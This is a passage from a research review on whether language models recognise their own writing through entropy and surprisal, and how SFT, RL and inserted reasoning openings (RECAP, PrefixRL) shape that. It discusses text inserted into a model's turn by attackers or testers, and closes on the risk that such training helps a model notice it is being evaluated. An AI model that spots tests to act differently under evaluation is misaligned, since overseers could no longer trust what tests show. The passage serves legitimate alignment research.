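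Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, equivalent to choosing among 1.02 equally likely options. On ordinary web text without chat formatting, the median was 1.74 nats, or about 5.7 options. Entropy was below 1 nat for nearly all the tokens in its own replies. The two sets of text also differ in format, subject and kind of writing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in entropy comes from authorship.

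Next, the researchers had Llama and four other tuned models, from the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answer the same 20 questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee or what causes earthquakes. Llama then read all five sets of answers placed in the assistant turn, in the user's turn, and without chat formatting. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was widest in the assistant turn.

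The researchers had each of the five models read all five models' answers in the assistant turn, and each was most certain, with the lowest entropy, when it read its own. If Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, they would have had the lowest entropy for every reader. If each reader's lowest entropy were equally likely to fall on any of the five models' answers, all five readers would score lowest on their own answers by chance only once in 3,125 tries.

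The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was about equally uncertain when reading the answers, whoever had written them, and the format made only a small difference. So the tuned model's answers aren't especially easy for every model with Llama's pretraining. But the base model hadn't written any of the answers, and this control doesn't show how it would respond to its own. Olmo 3's saved checkpoints let the researchers test each stage on its own text, and its base model showed almost no advantage.

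The effect grows with model size. Among models with around 2 billion weights, entropy was about the same on their own answers as on other models' answers, or slightly higher. The gap widened at around 8 and 30 billion weights, and at around 70 billion, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on the models' own answers. Each size class had only two or three models, from different families. The comparison answers also came from models with 27 to 72 billion weights, so the small models' clumsy answers were compared with more fluent ones. This, rather than a failure to pick up on their own text, could explain part of the absence of the effect at 2 billion weights. All these models are well behind the current frontier. The trend suggests that the effect would be larger in today's models, but eleven models are too few to extrapolate confidently.

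Asvin G. and Lindsey report in their abstract that entropy is three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy, across model families and sizes. They don't repeat the ratio or identify the comparison behind it. Llama's two medians differ by a factor of 87, so they can't be the source. The cross-reading experiment might give such a ratio for the largest models, but not across sizes, because the smallest models show no gap. The ratio most likely comes from comparing assistant turns with user turns. If so, it combines the effects of the model's own words and the assistant's role, and it shouldn't be taken as the strength of self-recognition.

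### The same model in character

To see whether this depends on the Assistant character, the researchers repeated the cross-reading after telling all five models to write as a pirate and, in another run, as a scientist. Each model was again most certain on its own answers, so the effect doesn't require the Assistant's usual voice.

They also tested Llama 3.1 70B alone, having it write answers as each of eight characters and then read every answer as each of the eight. Its entropy was lower when the reading character matched the writing one, and lowest when both were the Assistant. The base model showed the same pattern much more weakly. The model's weights were the same for every character, so its uncertainty depends on how well the text fits the character it is currently playing, not on a fixed signature that the weights leave on text. If a developer changes the system prompt (the instructions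 at the start of a conversation) partway through, the model's own earlier replies may therefore look somewhat foreign to it.

Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest, based on the low value for the Assistant, that two things matter: how likely the text is under the model's current predictions, and how much the model has been trained on that kind of text. The amount of training does not depend on who wrote this particular reply.

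### Recognition or predictability

All of this could happen without the model recognizing its own text. The fitted formula depends on excess surprisal and has no term for authorship. At temperature 1, that excess averages zero on a model's own text and is usually positive on text by another author. With a sensitivity of 0.3, an excess of 0.9 nats, like the stranger's in the basil example, would add 0.27 nats to the entropy at each step. A model that becomes less certain after surprising words would therefore tend to be most certain on its own answers, which would produce the pattern in the cross-reading experiment. This would also explain why the base model showed no such pattern, since it was not one of the five authors.

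A test could separate the two by using answers from another writer whose average surprisal matches the model's own, like the writer who never says "light". Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't match the answers this way. They present the response to surprise as at least a partial explanation of the effect, and they think other cues, such as style or a comparison with stored intentions, probably contribute too.

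Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, independently measured the drop in uncertainty and offered another explanation. They used a "branching factor", the perplexity of the model's own output. It was about 12 for the base Llama 3 70B model and 1.2 after tuning, and in most tasks it fell further as the text grew longer.

They suspect that the low-uncertainty paths already exist in the base model, and that tuning mainly teaches the model to start with stock phrases, such as "Sure", that lead into them. When they tested this by giving base models openings of the kind that tuned models write, the branching factor fell faster than when the base models continued from their own openings. So a model can become more certain on text it didn't write just because the text starts like an assistant's reply. This explains much of the difference between chat and web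 text. It explains the cross-reading result less well, because the other four models also write like assistants and each reader still did best on its own answers.

The instructions around a text also affect the probabilities a model assigns to it. In *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote poems and then scored the same words under different instructions, either to write a poem or to respond to one as a reader. The probabilities shifted about 1.8 times as much when the instructions changed from writing to reading as when they only rephrased the request to write. The shift was largest at the start of the poem and faded as the text went on. The instructions alone caused these shifts, so a difference in probabilities between the assistant's turn and the user's turn isn't enough to show that the model has identified who wrote the text.

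Some of a model's uncertainty is only about wording. Liang and colleagues point out that a model answering an opinion question may spread its probabilities over many phrasings of the same view. A drop in entropy on the model's own answers might therefore reflect familiar phrasing as much as familiar content.

A model that predicts its own words with more certainty than other people's still processes the two differently, which is all that implicit recognition requires. But a model that responds only to predictability would treat an intruder's ordinary sentences as its own and its own unlikely sentences as foreign. This matters for the fourth premise, that the signal points to authorship.

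### Openings that the model had not planned

The haggis experiment tests a more specific kind of surprise, a conflict with what the model was about to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts like the two about haggis, on subjects such as foods, sports, chemical elements and philosophers. In each pair, the open prompt let the model choose the topic and the specific prompt named it.

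The researchers first sampled 50 answers to each of the open prompts at temperature 1. In every domain, the tuned model gave its most common topic much more often than the base model did, and it named fewer different topics. If a model nearly always names the same food, its choice is largely fixed before it writes the first word. The researchers call the spread of possible topics semantic entropy, to distinguish it from uncertainty about the next token.

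The researchers then took the openings of the tuned model's answers to the specific prompts, such as "Haggis is", "Hockey is an" and "Mercury is a", and placed each one after either the specific prompt or the open one. The model wrote ten continuations in each condition, and they averaged its entropy from the 6th token to the 300th.

In all eight domains, the tuned model was less sure of what came next when the opening followed the open prompt, and so wasn't what the model was likely to write. (One sentence in the body of the paper states this result backwards, but the figure's caption and the abstract agree with the version given here.) The base model showed the reverse. The researchers suggest that it had no settled topic for the opening to contradict, so naming haggis only narrowed the possibilities.

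A clash at the first words can thus affect the rest of the reply, even when it wouldn't show up in the total surprisal. However, an average over nearly 300 tokens doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because a steady rise and a large early one that soon fades could produce the same average.

The openings may also have clashed with the model's usual phrasing as well as its choice of topic. In a sample transcript that the researchers reproduce, the tuned model answered a similar open request freely, beginning "The concept I've chosen to explain is" and then naming quantum entanglement. If it normally introduces its choice this way, "Haggis is" is an unusual opening whatever the food. Giving the model its own favorite food in the same abrupt form would show how much of the effect comes from the topic and how much from the phrasing.

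Forcing a model to use a different word can also make its answer worse. Yang and Holtzman made tuned models choose an alternative to their top-ranked token partway through a reasoning problem, and accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that these models commit early to a particular path. Text inserted into the assistant turn could do similar damage, whether or not the model registers it as foreign. So a worse answer is weak evidence that the model recognized the change, because the replacement word may have been a mistake that the model then built on.

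### Simple questions and longer tasks

These experiments used short, ordinary prompts. The 20 cross-reading questions covered subjects such as dark matter and the French Revolution, on which assistants have standard answers, and the topic-commitment experiment used only eight pairs. Models may favor particular wording or topics less strongly when a request is unusual or follows a long conversation. The cross-reading results are more robust than the rest because they hold for five model families. The internal curves, the steering, the one-token test and the haggis experiment used only Llama 3.1 70B and its base model.

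The largest gap is in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps with tools. It may write a command, receive a page of output, write a sentence about it and then open a file, so the transcript alternates between on-policy and off-policy text every few lines. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test this setting and say they don't know how the effect would behave there. By their formula, a page of surprising tool output should leave the model less certain, so its next sentence would start from higher entropy even though nobody had tampered with it. An inserted command might then stand out less than it would in a chat about coffee, unless the network also tracks which parts of the transcript are labeled as its own.

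## Supervised training on answers written by people

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage of training that treats the assistant turn differently from the rest of a transcript. In the simplest case, the model learns to predict example answers written by people. Databricks-Dolly-15K, for example, is a public collection of about 15,000 requests, from factual questions to creative writing, with human answers.

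This training arguably makes surprise a poor sign of authorship. The model learns to speak as the assistant from text it didn't write, so it often sees surprising words in its own turn, practices continuing from them, and comes to find them less surprising. This argument is an inference from the training procedure. Some experiments bear on parts of it, and not all of them support it.

### Teacher forcing and assistant-only loss

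SFT, like pretraining, has the model predict each token from the actual words before it. Researchers call this teacher forcing, a term that *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) credits to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how poor the predictions were:

L = −Σ ln p(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁)

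Each term is the surprisal of one token, so SFT works directly on the quantity that might expose an insertion.

The loss usually counts only the assistant's tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting it to zero everywhere else, because the model should learn to answer questions rather than predict them, and might otherwise memorize prompts. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) excludes the user's instructions and the control tokens from the loss. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) scores only the final turn and uses all earlier turns only as context.

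Suppose a person answered the question about basil with "Water it when the top of the soil feels light and the pot weighs little". If the model gave "light" a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.61 nats to the loss, and the update makes the model more likely to write "light" there. The model then predicts the next word after "feels light", although it would usually have written "feels dry". The training target is the person's next word, "and".

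### Someone else wrote every assistant turn

Surprise is evidence that a model did not write an assistant turn only if surprising turns come from other authors more often than unsurprising ones do. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data written by people, every assistant turn comes from another author, so a surprising word doesn't change the probability that someone else wrote the turn. The loss also has no term for authorship.

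The model can still benefit from noticing surprising words, because an odd word often means more odd words will follow, in human answers as on web pages. It could become less certain after an odd word without connecting the oddness to who is writing.

However, training data that don't teach a connection need not erase one that the model already has. Pretraining text includes interviews, quotations and comment threads, where a sudden change in wording often does mean a new writer, and SFT uses far less text than pretraining. So the argument shows only that SFT gives the model no new reason to connect surprise with authorship in its own turn. (Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples has the opposite gap, since there the model writes every answer.)

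A related ability seems to need contrasting examples. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked versions of Olmo 3.1 32B whether researchers had added a concept to their activations. After further SFT on good answers, the model said yes more often when no concept had been added. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave it a modest ability to tell whether one had been added. However, the answers in each pair differed in quality, not authorship, and noticing altered activations is a different task from noticing altered text.

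### Carrying on from an odd word

Teacher forcing trains the model to continue after an unexpected word rather than correct it or remark on it, because the person who wrote the example chose the word deliberately and continued. The more often an example contains words the model wouldn't have chosen, the more practice the model gets at accepting them.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) similarly argues that a model trained only on correct preceding text doesn't learn to recognize its own errors, so it continues reasoning from a flawed step.

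*Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this. In on-policy distillation, a small "student" model writes an answer and a larger "teacher" model supplies the target probabilities for each token. When the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-weight student only on mathematics problems that it often failed, accuracy fell in all eight setups they counted, even as the student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's. The same method had raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%. They attribute the decline to the teacher predicting, after a wrong step, how the wrong solution would continue. The main test had only 30 problems, and they claim only that the direction of the effect is consistent. They also didn't isolate the cause, since the successful run used a different student as well as easier problems.

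Some supervised data do reward a model for objecting. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) describes training a model that reasons about images of city streets. In some examples, the developers replace the correct image region with a wrong one and train the model to continue with "Wait, the selected region is background" and then the right region. This comes close to rewarding the model for saying that something was inserted.

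*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds corrections from a student model's own reasoning. A teacher model follows the reasoning and intervenes when the probability it assigns to a step falls below a threshold. The threshold is lower where the teacher is uncertain, so it is a rough test of excess surprisal under the teacher. The training example keeps the student's bad step, adds an explicit transition, and continues with the teacher's correction.

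In both cases the model learns to say that something is wrong, not that someone else wrote it. A sentence written by someone else can be correct. The student's bad steps are its own words, so they don't surprise it much, and those examples may even teach it to look for errors without relying on surprise.

### Human answers become less surprising

Supervised fine-tuning on another writer's answers brings the model's probabilities closer to that writer's. If the two matched, the writer's text would have zero excess surprisal on average. The answers would still have some surprisal, because people are unpredictable, but on average no more than the model's probabilities predict.

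The excess can shrink faster than the surprisal. In the toy model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the stranger's words averaged 1.71 nats of surprisal, an excess of 0.90. If training moves the model halfway to the stranger, to probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, the stranger's average surprisal falls by less than a third, to 1.18 nats, but the excess falls to 0.11.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) measured how surprising different answers to the Dolly requests were to two instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models. The models wrote their own answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes those answers more predictable than plain samples. The table gives the median perplexity and the corresponding surprisal per token in nats.

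| Who wrote the answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1.32 (0.28) | 1.21 (0.19) |
| Other models of similar size | 2.60 (0.96) | 2.11 (0.75) |
| People | 7.04 (1.95) | 5.44 (1.69) |

They then fine-tuned the models on the human answers and tested them on about 1,500 held-out ones. The smaller model's average perplexity on these fell from 8.33 to 4.34, and the larger model's from 5.94 to 3.68. So a fairly small amount of SFT removes much of the surprise. How much excess surprise remains also depends on the tuned models' entropy, which these figures don't include.

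Fine-tuning also reduced the models' tendency to prefer their own text when judging answers, and fine-tuning on human-written answers reduced it most. Earlier research had linked that preference to low perplexity, so this result indirectly supports the idea that SFT on human-written answers makes a model's own text less distinctive to the model.

The reduction in surprise applies to text by writers like those in the training data. A model that has learned to predict the style of the people who wrote Dolly's answers might still assign low probability to an attacker's instructions, or to another assistant's enthusiasm for blockbuster games. A word that doesn't fit its context, such as "trombone" in a sentence about soil, would remain unlikely after training on any sensible collection of answers.

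### Exposure bias

A model trained only on answers written by people first has to continue from its own text when people start using it. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. The usual worry is that one mistake puts the model in a context unlike any it has trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely.

The evidence for exposure bias is mixed. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), researchers gave a language model 100-token openings made of real text, its own samples, real text with the words shuffled, or random words. The model still wrote fairly good text after the shuffled openings, where exposure bias should have made its errors accumulate. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats exposure bias as an ordinary problem of generalization, meaning how well a model handles contexts it hasn't trained on. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022)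 compares teacher forcing to learning a skill by copying an expert's moves, and reports that models trained this way do accumulate errors.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues against the idea that each new token adds the same independent risk of error, because a model looks back over its whole text and can recover from small mistakes. Wang, Yan and colleagues still found a growing gap in a newer model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights that had trained on a larger model's solutions. The longer the reasoning got, the more the model's predictions on its own reasoning differed from its predictions on the larger model's. But a model's predictions differ between two texts even when it handles both well, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model was doing worse.

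This research concerns how well models continue their own text, not whether they can recognize it. But the shuffled-word result suggests that a model can recover from very surprising text without commenting on it, much as a model with an inserted preference for blockbusters might drift back to indie games.

Exposure bias might also lead a model to treat its own replies as the strange ones. Human answers are much more surprising to a model than its own, so after SFT on human answers alone, the predictable assistant turns it writes itself would be the unfamiliar ones. This is speculation, and the nearest evidence is against it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that after SFT, Olmo 3 was already more certain on its own answers than on other models' in the assistant turn.

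### Confidence in the assistant turn

Asvin G. and Lindsey were surprised that SFT had this effect, since SFT doesn't use the model's own samples. They suggest the assistant-only loss may be responsible. Training on assistant turns could make the model more confident there, so that more of its own words have low surprisal. Low-surprisal words make its next predictions more certain, which could reinforce the effect as the reply goes on. They haven't tested this explanation.

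If they are right, SFT could strengthen the cue. Suppose training makes the toy model more confident in its preferences, so that its probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The stranger's average excess surprisal then rises from 0.90 to 2.42 nats, about three standard deviations of the model's own surprisal, so a single word becomes much better evidence of whether the model wrote the turn.

The answers used in SFT probably determine whether it makes the model more confident in its own preferences or pulls it toward other writers. A model has to spread its probabilities out to predict varied human writing well, but concentrate them to predict answers that another model wrote at a low temperature. If so, the assistant-only loss mostly limits the change to the assistant's turns, but the confidence comes from predictable answers. Testing this would require fine-tuning the same base model on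 human answers and, separately, on model-written ones, with the same loss, and comparing how the two models respond to insertions.

### Answers written by models

Much supervised data now comes from other models. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.25 million examples, with answers and reasoning mainly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They also used DeepSeek R1 to write new answers to requests from OpenAssistant, a collection in which volunteers wrote the original replies. Other recent models are trained in a similar way. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) names Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as systems that combine SFT and RL with distillation.

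The point about foreign authors still applies to such answers, since someone else wrote them. But Schaffelder and Gatt's medians suggest that they contain much less surprise than human answers, and so give the model less practice at accepting odd words. The Olmo developers also removed answers that mentioned other AI developers, which deletes the plainest clue to who wrote the text but leaves the style in place. Because of this choice of data, the experiments on Olmo 3's training stages provide little evidence about SFT on human answers.

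Another practice is to train a model on its own answers or on its own rewording of someone else's, mainly because unfamiliar answers can damage skills the model already has. In Wu, Tam and colleagues' *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model wrote 32 answers to each training problem, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the reference solution. For a set of programming problems, average perplexity was 4.83 for the reference solutions, 1.69 for the model's rewordings of them, and 1.16 for the model's own answers. In a mathematics example, surprise spiked often in the reference solution and almost never in the model's own.

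Training on the programming reference solutions lowered the model's scores on other tasks by about 35% on average. Training on its own answers raised them by about 3%. Researchers have since tried several versions of this:

- *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses answers sampled from the model to preserve its usual way of reasoning.
- *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) has the model restate each reference answer in its own words.
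- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, use reinforcement learning to train a separate rewriter, so that the new answers come closer to what the model would naturally say.
- *Stick to What You Know* (2026) removes facts that the base model doesn't recall, even true ones, such as how much a groundhog eats in a day.

Much of the argument about SFT reverses when a model trains on its own answers. These contain few surprising words for the model to get used to, and training on them makes human text more surprising to it. When Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned the smaller Llama on its own answers, its average perplexity on human answers rose from 8.33 to 11.04. When they instead used answers from several models, including Llama itself, it fell to 6.88.

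Wu and colleagues also tried training on the reference solutions while leaving the most surprising tokens, about a fifth to a quarter of the total, out of the loss. This preserved the model's other skills about as well as training on self-written answers did. The model would still practice continuing from unexpected words, since they remain in the context, but training wouldn't directly make those words more likely, whereas ordinary SFT does both. Such a model might still find words that someone else put in its turn surprising, yet continue from them without objecting.

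Filtering a model's own answers and training it on the good ones is close to reinforcement learning. The main difference is that SFT usually uses a fixed set of answers sampled from the model before training, while reinforcement learning samples new ones as the model changes.

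## Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on assistant turns that it sampled itself, and these rarely contain words to which it gave low probability. RL also tends to concentrate the model's probability on fewer next words, so the model more often gives almost no probability to another writer's words. Both effects should make surprise a better sign that somebody else wrote part of the turn.

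### The basil example after RL

Suppose RL changes the toy model's probabilities for "dry", "light" and "dusty" from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The entropy of this distribution falls from 0.80 to 0.15 nats. The table shows how much other writers' words now stand out.

| Who picks the words | Average excess before RL | Average excess after RL | KL before RL | KL after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
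| The stranger | +0.90 | +3.33 | 0.68 | 2.45 |
| Never "light" | 0.00 | +0.93 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Always "dry" | −0.45 | −0.12 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| The model, temperature 2 | +0.29 | +0.70 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| The model as it was before RL | 0 | +1.11 | 0 | 0.46 |

The stranger's excess surprisal is now 3.33 nats. An ideal judge who sees one word and knows both sets of probabilities errs 11.5% of the time, down from 25%. Ten of the stranger's words now supply about 25 nats of evidence instead of 7. The writer who never uses "light" now stands out too, because that writer's average surprisal no longer equals the model's entropy.

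A test for high surprisal still misses the writer who always picks "dry". This writer is also harder to catch with any test, because each word now provides about a twelfth as much evidence as before. RL therefore makes it harder to detect an intruder who can guess the model's most likely words.

### How much entropy RL removes

Early evidence came from measuring how varied models' answers were. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model to summarize Reddit posts, then applied RL with scores from a model of human preferences. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RL than after SFT alone, in both phrasing and meaning. A third measure, whether summaries contradicted each other, showed no meaningful difference,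 and neither did their initial tests on instruction following.

Later researchers measured entropy directly, mostly in RL on problems with checkable answers. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues report that entropy drops sharply early in training unless developers intervene. It had fallen by 73% after 200 updates, about a twelfth of the way through training. By comparison, the toy model's entropy fell by 81%, from 0.80 to 0.15.

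Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to which words appear in high-scoring answers. If answers with "dry" score above average, RL raises a probability that was already high, and entropy falls. If an answer with the rarer "light" scores well, RL raises a low probability, and entropy can rise. The first case dominated throughout their runs.

The training algorithm adds its own bias. Two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, reuse each batch of answers for several updates and limit how far those updates can move a token's probability, often to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability near 1 can't rise by 20%, so the upper limit mostly holds back rarer tokens, which lowers entropy. The lower limit mostly protects rarer tokens from further cuts, which raises entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement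 Learning*, found that the upper limit has the larger effect when the two limits are the same size. Entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models even when the scores were random, so part of the sharpening doesn't depend on which answers are good.

Park and colleagues also measured how concentrated a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's next-token predictions became as it trained on school mathematics problems. Over 360 updates, the share of positions where the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 rose from 63% to 86%, while the share where it was below 0.7 fell from 12% to 3%. When the top token has a probability of at least 0.99, any other token has a surprisal of at least 4.6 nats.

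These figures support the example but also show that it is exaggerated. The toy model starts at 0.7, whereas the Qwen model was already nearly certain at most positions before RL began. Many of those positions must be ones where any competent writer would continue the same way, such as the second half of a long word. A sentence the model did not write may not surprise it at those positions.

### Sharpening depends on the recipe

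*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 updates. It attributes the fall to a loop in which RL makes winning answers more likely, the model tries fewer alternatives, and the same answers keep winning. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) reviews other proposed causes, including the network's architecture, and proposes one more, random error that builds up over long training.

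Developers have good reason to prevent this loss of entropy, because a model that stops trying alternatives also stops improving. *STARE* (2026) adjusts each token's weight in training according to its surprisal and steers entropy toward a target over thousands of updates. Cui and colleagues report in verl's *Recipe* (2025) that their method kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did after GRPO's entropy had leveled off. For a model trained in either way, surprise would be a weaker cue than the toy example suggests.

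RL may not be the stage that narrows a model most, either. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, using the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models. Averaged over 15 tasks, the reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity in SFT and 4% in DPO, then regained 4% in RL. A version that answers directly lost 38% in SFT, 23% in DPO and 5% in RL. When the Olmo developers applied RL straight to the base model, it kept 93% of its diversity.

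Diversity of meaning differs from entropy, though, because surprisal depends on wording. Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version's wording became more uniform during RL on nearly all tasks, even where the meanings became more varied. The effect also depends on the task. In the direct-answer version, RL removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics. Models that went straight from pretraining to RL kept nearly all of the base model's diversity in creative writing, which their scores did not cover. RL on mathematics may therefore do little to sharpen a model's predictions about basil.

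### Harmless departures look foreign too

Sharper predictions make any departure from the model's most likely wording more surprising, regardless of who wrote it. In the toy model, the surprisal of "light" rises from 1.61 to 3.91 nats, although "light" is still sensible advice. At temperature 2, the model's own words have an average excess of 0.70 nats instead of 0.29. If a user resumes a conversation that began before RL, the earlier replies have an excess of 1.11 nats, more than the stranger's words had in the original example.

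A model that treated high surprisal as proof of another author would therefore attribute some of its own text to someone else and flag trivial edits. Its entropy would not reveal this problem. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the more a model's entropy collapses, the worse its probabilities match how often it is right. Such a model may give a reasonable word a probability of 0.01.

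### A stronger signal without a contrast

A model can have a strong surprise signal and never learn what it indicates. In pure on-policy RL, every assistant turn is the model's own, including the odd ones, so attributing a surprising word to someone else would never have raised the score. SFT on human answers has the opposite gap, since it contains none of the model's own turns. Running one after the other gives the model both kinds of text, but within each stage a single assumption about who wrote the turn is always correct.

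RL transcripts contain text from other writers outside the assistant turn, so the model could learn that surprising text tends to come from elsewhere. But it doesn't need surprise to identify the writer during training, because the turn labels are always correct. Text inserted into the assistant turn carries the assistant's label, so the label doesn't reveal the insertion.

Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a model might still benefit from recognizing its own text, because more certain predictions reduce the noise that sampling adds, which might help when the model is acting rather than predicting someone else. But if the model is always the one acting in the assistant turn, it can get that benefit by being certain throughout the turn, without checking who wrote the words.

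This makes it hard to interpret a difference that grows during RL. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the gap in entropy between Olmo 3's own answers and other models' answers widened somewhat at that stage. Sharpening alone could cause this, even if the model's response to surprise stayed the same. With the sensitivity of 0.3 used earlier, the stranger's words would add 0.27 nats of entropy at each step before RL and about 1 nat after it. The researchers leave open whether on-policy RL produces a qualitatively different kind of recognition.

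### Samples that have gone stale

In practice, RL is rarely purely on-policy. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, explain that developers usually reuse a batch of answers for several updates, typically about four. By the last update, the model is learning from answers that a slightly different version of itself wrote. The sampling software and the training software also compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer.

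Tian and colleagues extended this to 1,024 updates per batch. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to answers that had scored below average and contained a token whose probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its value at sampling, a rise in surprisal of at least 9.2 nats. Removing those tokens from training didn't help, but removing the tokens after them did, because the model had been learning to continue from words it would now almost never write.

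Stale samples put surprising text into the assistant turn, but the model itself wrote that text at an earlier stage. If the model learned anything about authorship from these samples, it would be that surprising words can be its own. By default, Tian and colleagues' remedy also drops whole answers from the update in the most surprising cases.

### Surprise as the model's own slip

During on-policy RL, an odd word in the assistant turn is there because the model sampled something unlikely. If it wrote "trombone" and then recovered with "sorry, dry", the answer would probably score better than if it had kept writing about trombones. RL can therefore teach a model to respond to surprise by correcting itself. Models trained this way are known for "aha moments", in which they reconsider an earlier step and change their approach.

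*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that models tend to check and correct themselves where their entropy is high, and Asvin G. and Lindsey showed that surprising words raise entropy. An inserted word that surprises the model could therefore lead it to correct itself without considering who wrote the word. This is an inference from two separate findings.

A single odd word is usually the model's own slip. Suppose the stranger replaces one word in a thousand in the sharpened toy model's replies. The model itself departs from "dry" 3% of the time, and the stranger 80%, so only about 2.6% of the words other than "dry" come from the stranger. Ten words from the stranger, however, provide about 25 nats of evidence, far more than the 7 needed to overcome odds of a thousand to one. Real text is less clear-cut, because one unlikely word of the model's own can lead to others.

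A model that has learned to correct its own slips would reject an inserted opinion but still say, if asked, that it had written it. This would fit Wang and colleagues' observation that models often return to their usual answer after a preference is inserted, without reporting that they hadn't written the inserted text. A strong preference of the model's own, such as one for indie games, could also explain the return.

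### Training from inserted openings

During RL, some developers now deliberately insert text that the model didn't write and has to continue. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this to make models safer. They first showed that models readily follow an opening. When four models had to continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, their average safety score fell by 36.4%. When the opening came from a safer model, scores rose by 91.7%.

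In the RECAP training method, some requests come with flawed reasoning from another model. Harmful requests get reasoning that leads toward compliance, and harmless ones get reasoning that leads toward refusal. The model writes the rest, and only the final answer is scored, so the model has to abandon the flawed reasoning to score well. The training leaves the inserted words out of the loss, so they can remain surprising to the model.

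RECAP raised safety scores by 12.3% on harmful requests and 21.0% on attempts to trick the model, compared with the same RL method without insertions. The gains also appeared on requests with no inserted opening. This matters because Asvin G. and Lindsey warn that a model continuing from an insertion is in an unfamiliar state, so it may not behave as it normally does.

The trained models reflected on and revised their reasoning more often. But the training rewarded them for abandoning bad reasoning and not for saying that somebody else had written it, which strengthens the habit of treating an insertion as one's own mistake. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts such openings into half of its training data and also scores the reasoning that follows. It produces the unsafe openings by giving the weaker model the same sentence to start from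 each time. If that sentence remains in the inserted text, the trained model could learn to spot it without using surprise.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses inserted openings for the opposite purpose. Its method, PrefixRL, gives the model the beginning of a correct solution to a problem it can rarely solve and trains it with RL to finish. The same run also includes the problems without openings. Continuing from the insertion is usually rewarded with this method, although the model sometimes learned to reject a poor strategy in the opening and find a better one.

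The starting model wrote most of these openings by sampling until it got a solution right, so they differ little from its ordinary samples. If a model solves a problem once in 512 tries, choosing a correct solution adds only ln 512, or 6.2 nats, of evidence that the solution isn't an ordinary sample, whatever its length. Openings from a different model family also worked, and those would contain more evidence that the model didn't write them.

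Developers could also vary the earlier turns of a conversation. Some tests already replay transcripts from other models, and an RL run could mix these with the model's own transcripts as history while training only the new reply. The model would then see its own text and other models' text under the same label. It could still ignore the difference unless the reply's score depended on who wrote the history.

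One published objection is that training on openings from other models would make a model even better at telling its own text from text it did not write. The model would then be more likely to notice when testers insert text, and so to realize it is being evaluated. This seems a realistic risk for RECAP because all of its inserted openings are flawed. A model that noticed it had not written the opening would have good reason to abandon the reasoning, even before it found the flaw. PrefixRL's openings are correct, so noticing this would give the model little reason to abandon them.

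Neither method separates authorship from quality. To do that, a developer would need good and bad openings from both the model and other writers, and a score that depends on who wrote them. The simplest version would ask the model whether it wrote the opening and reward a correct answer. The model might learn to recognize another writer's style or formatting instead of using surprise, so to teach it to use surprise, the developer would have to use openings from other writers that match the model's own in both.

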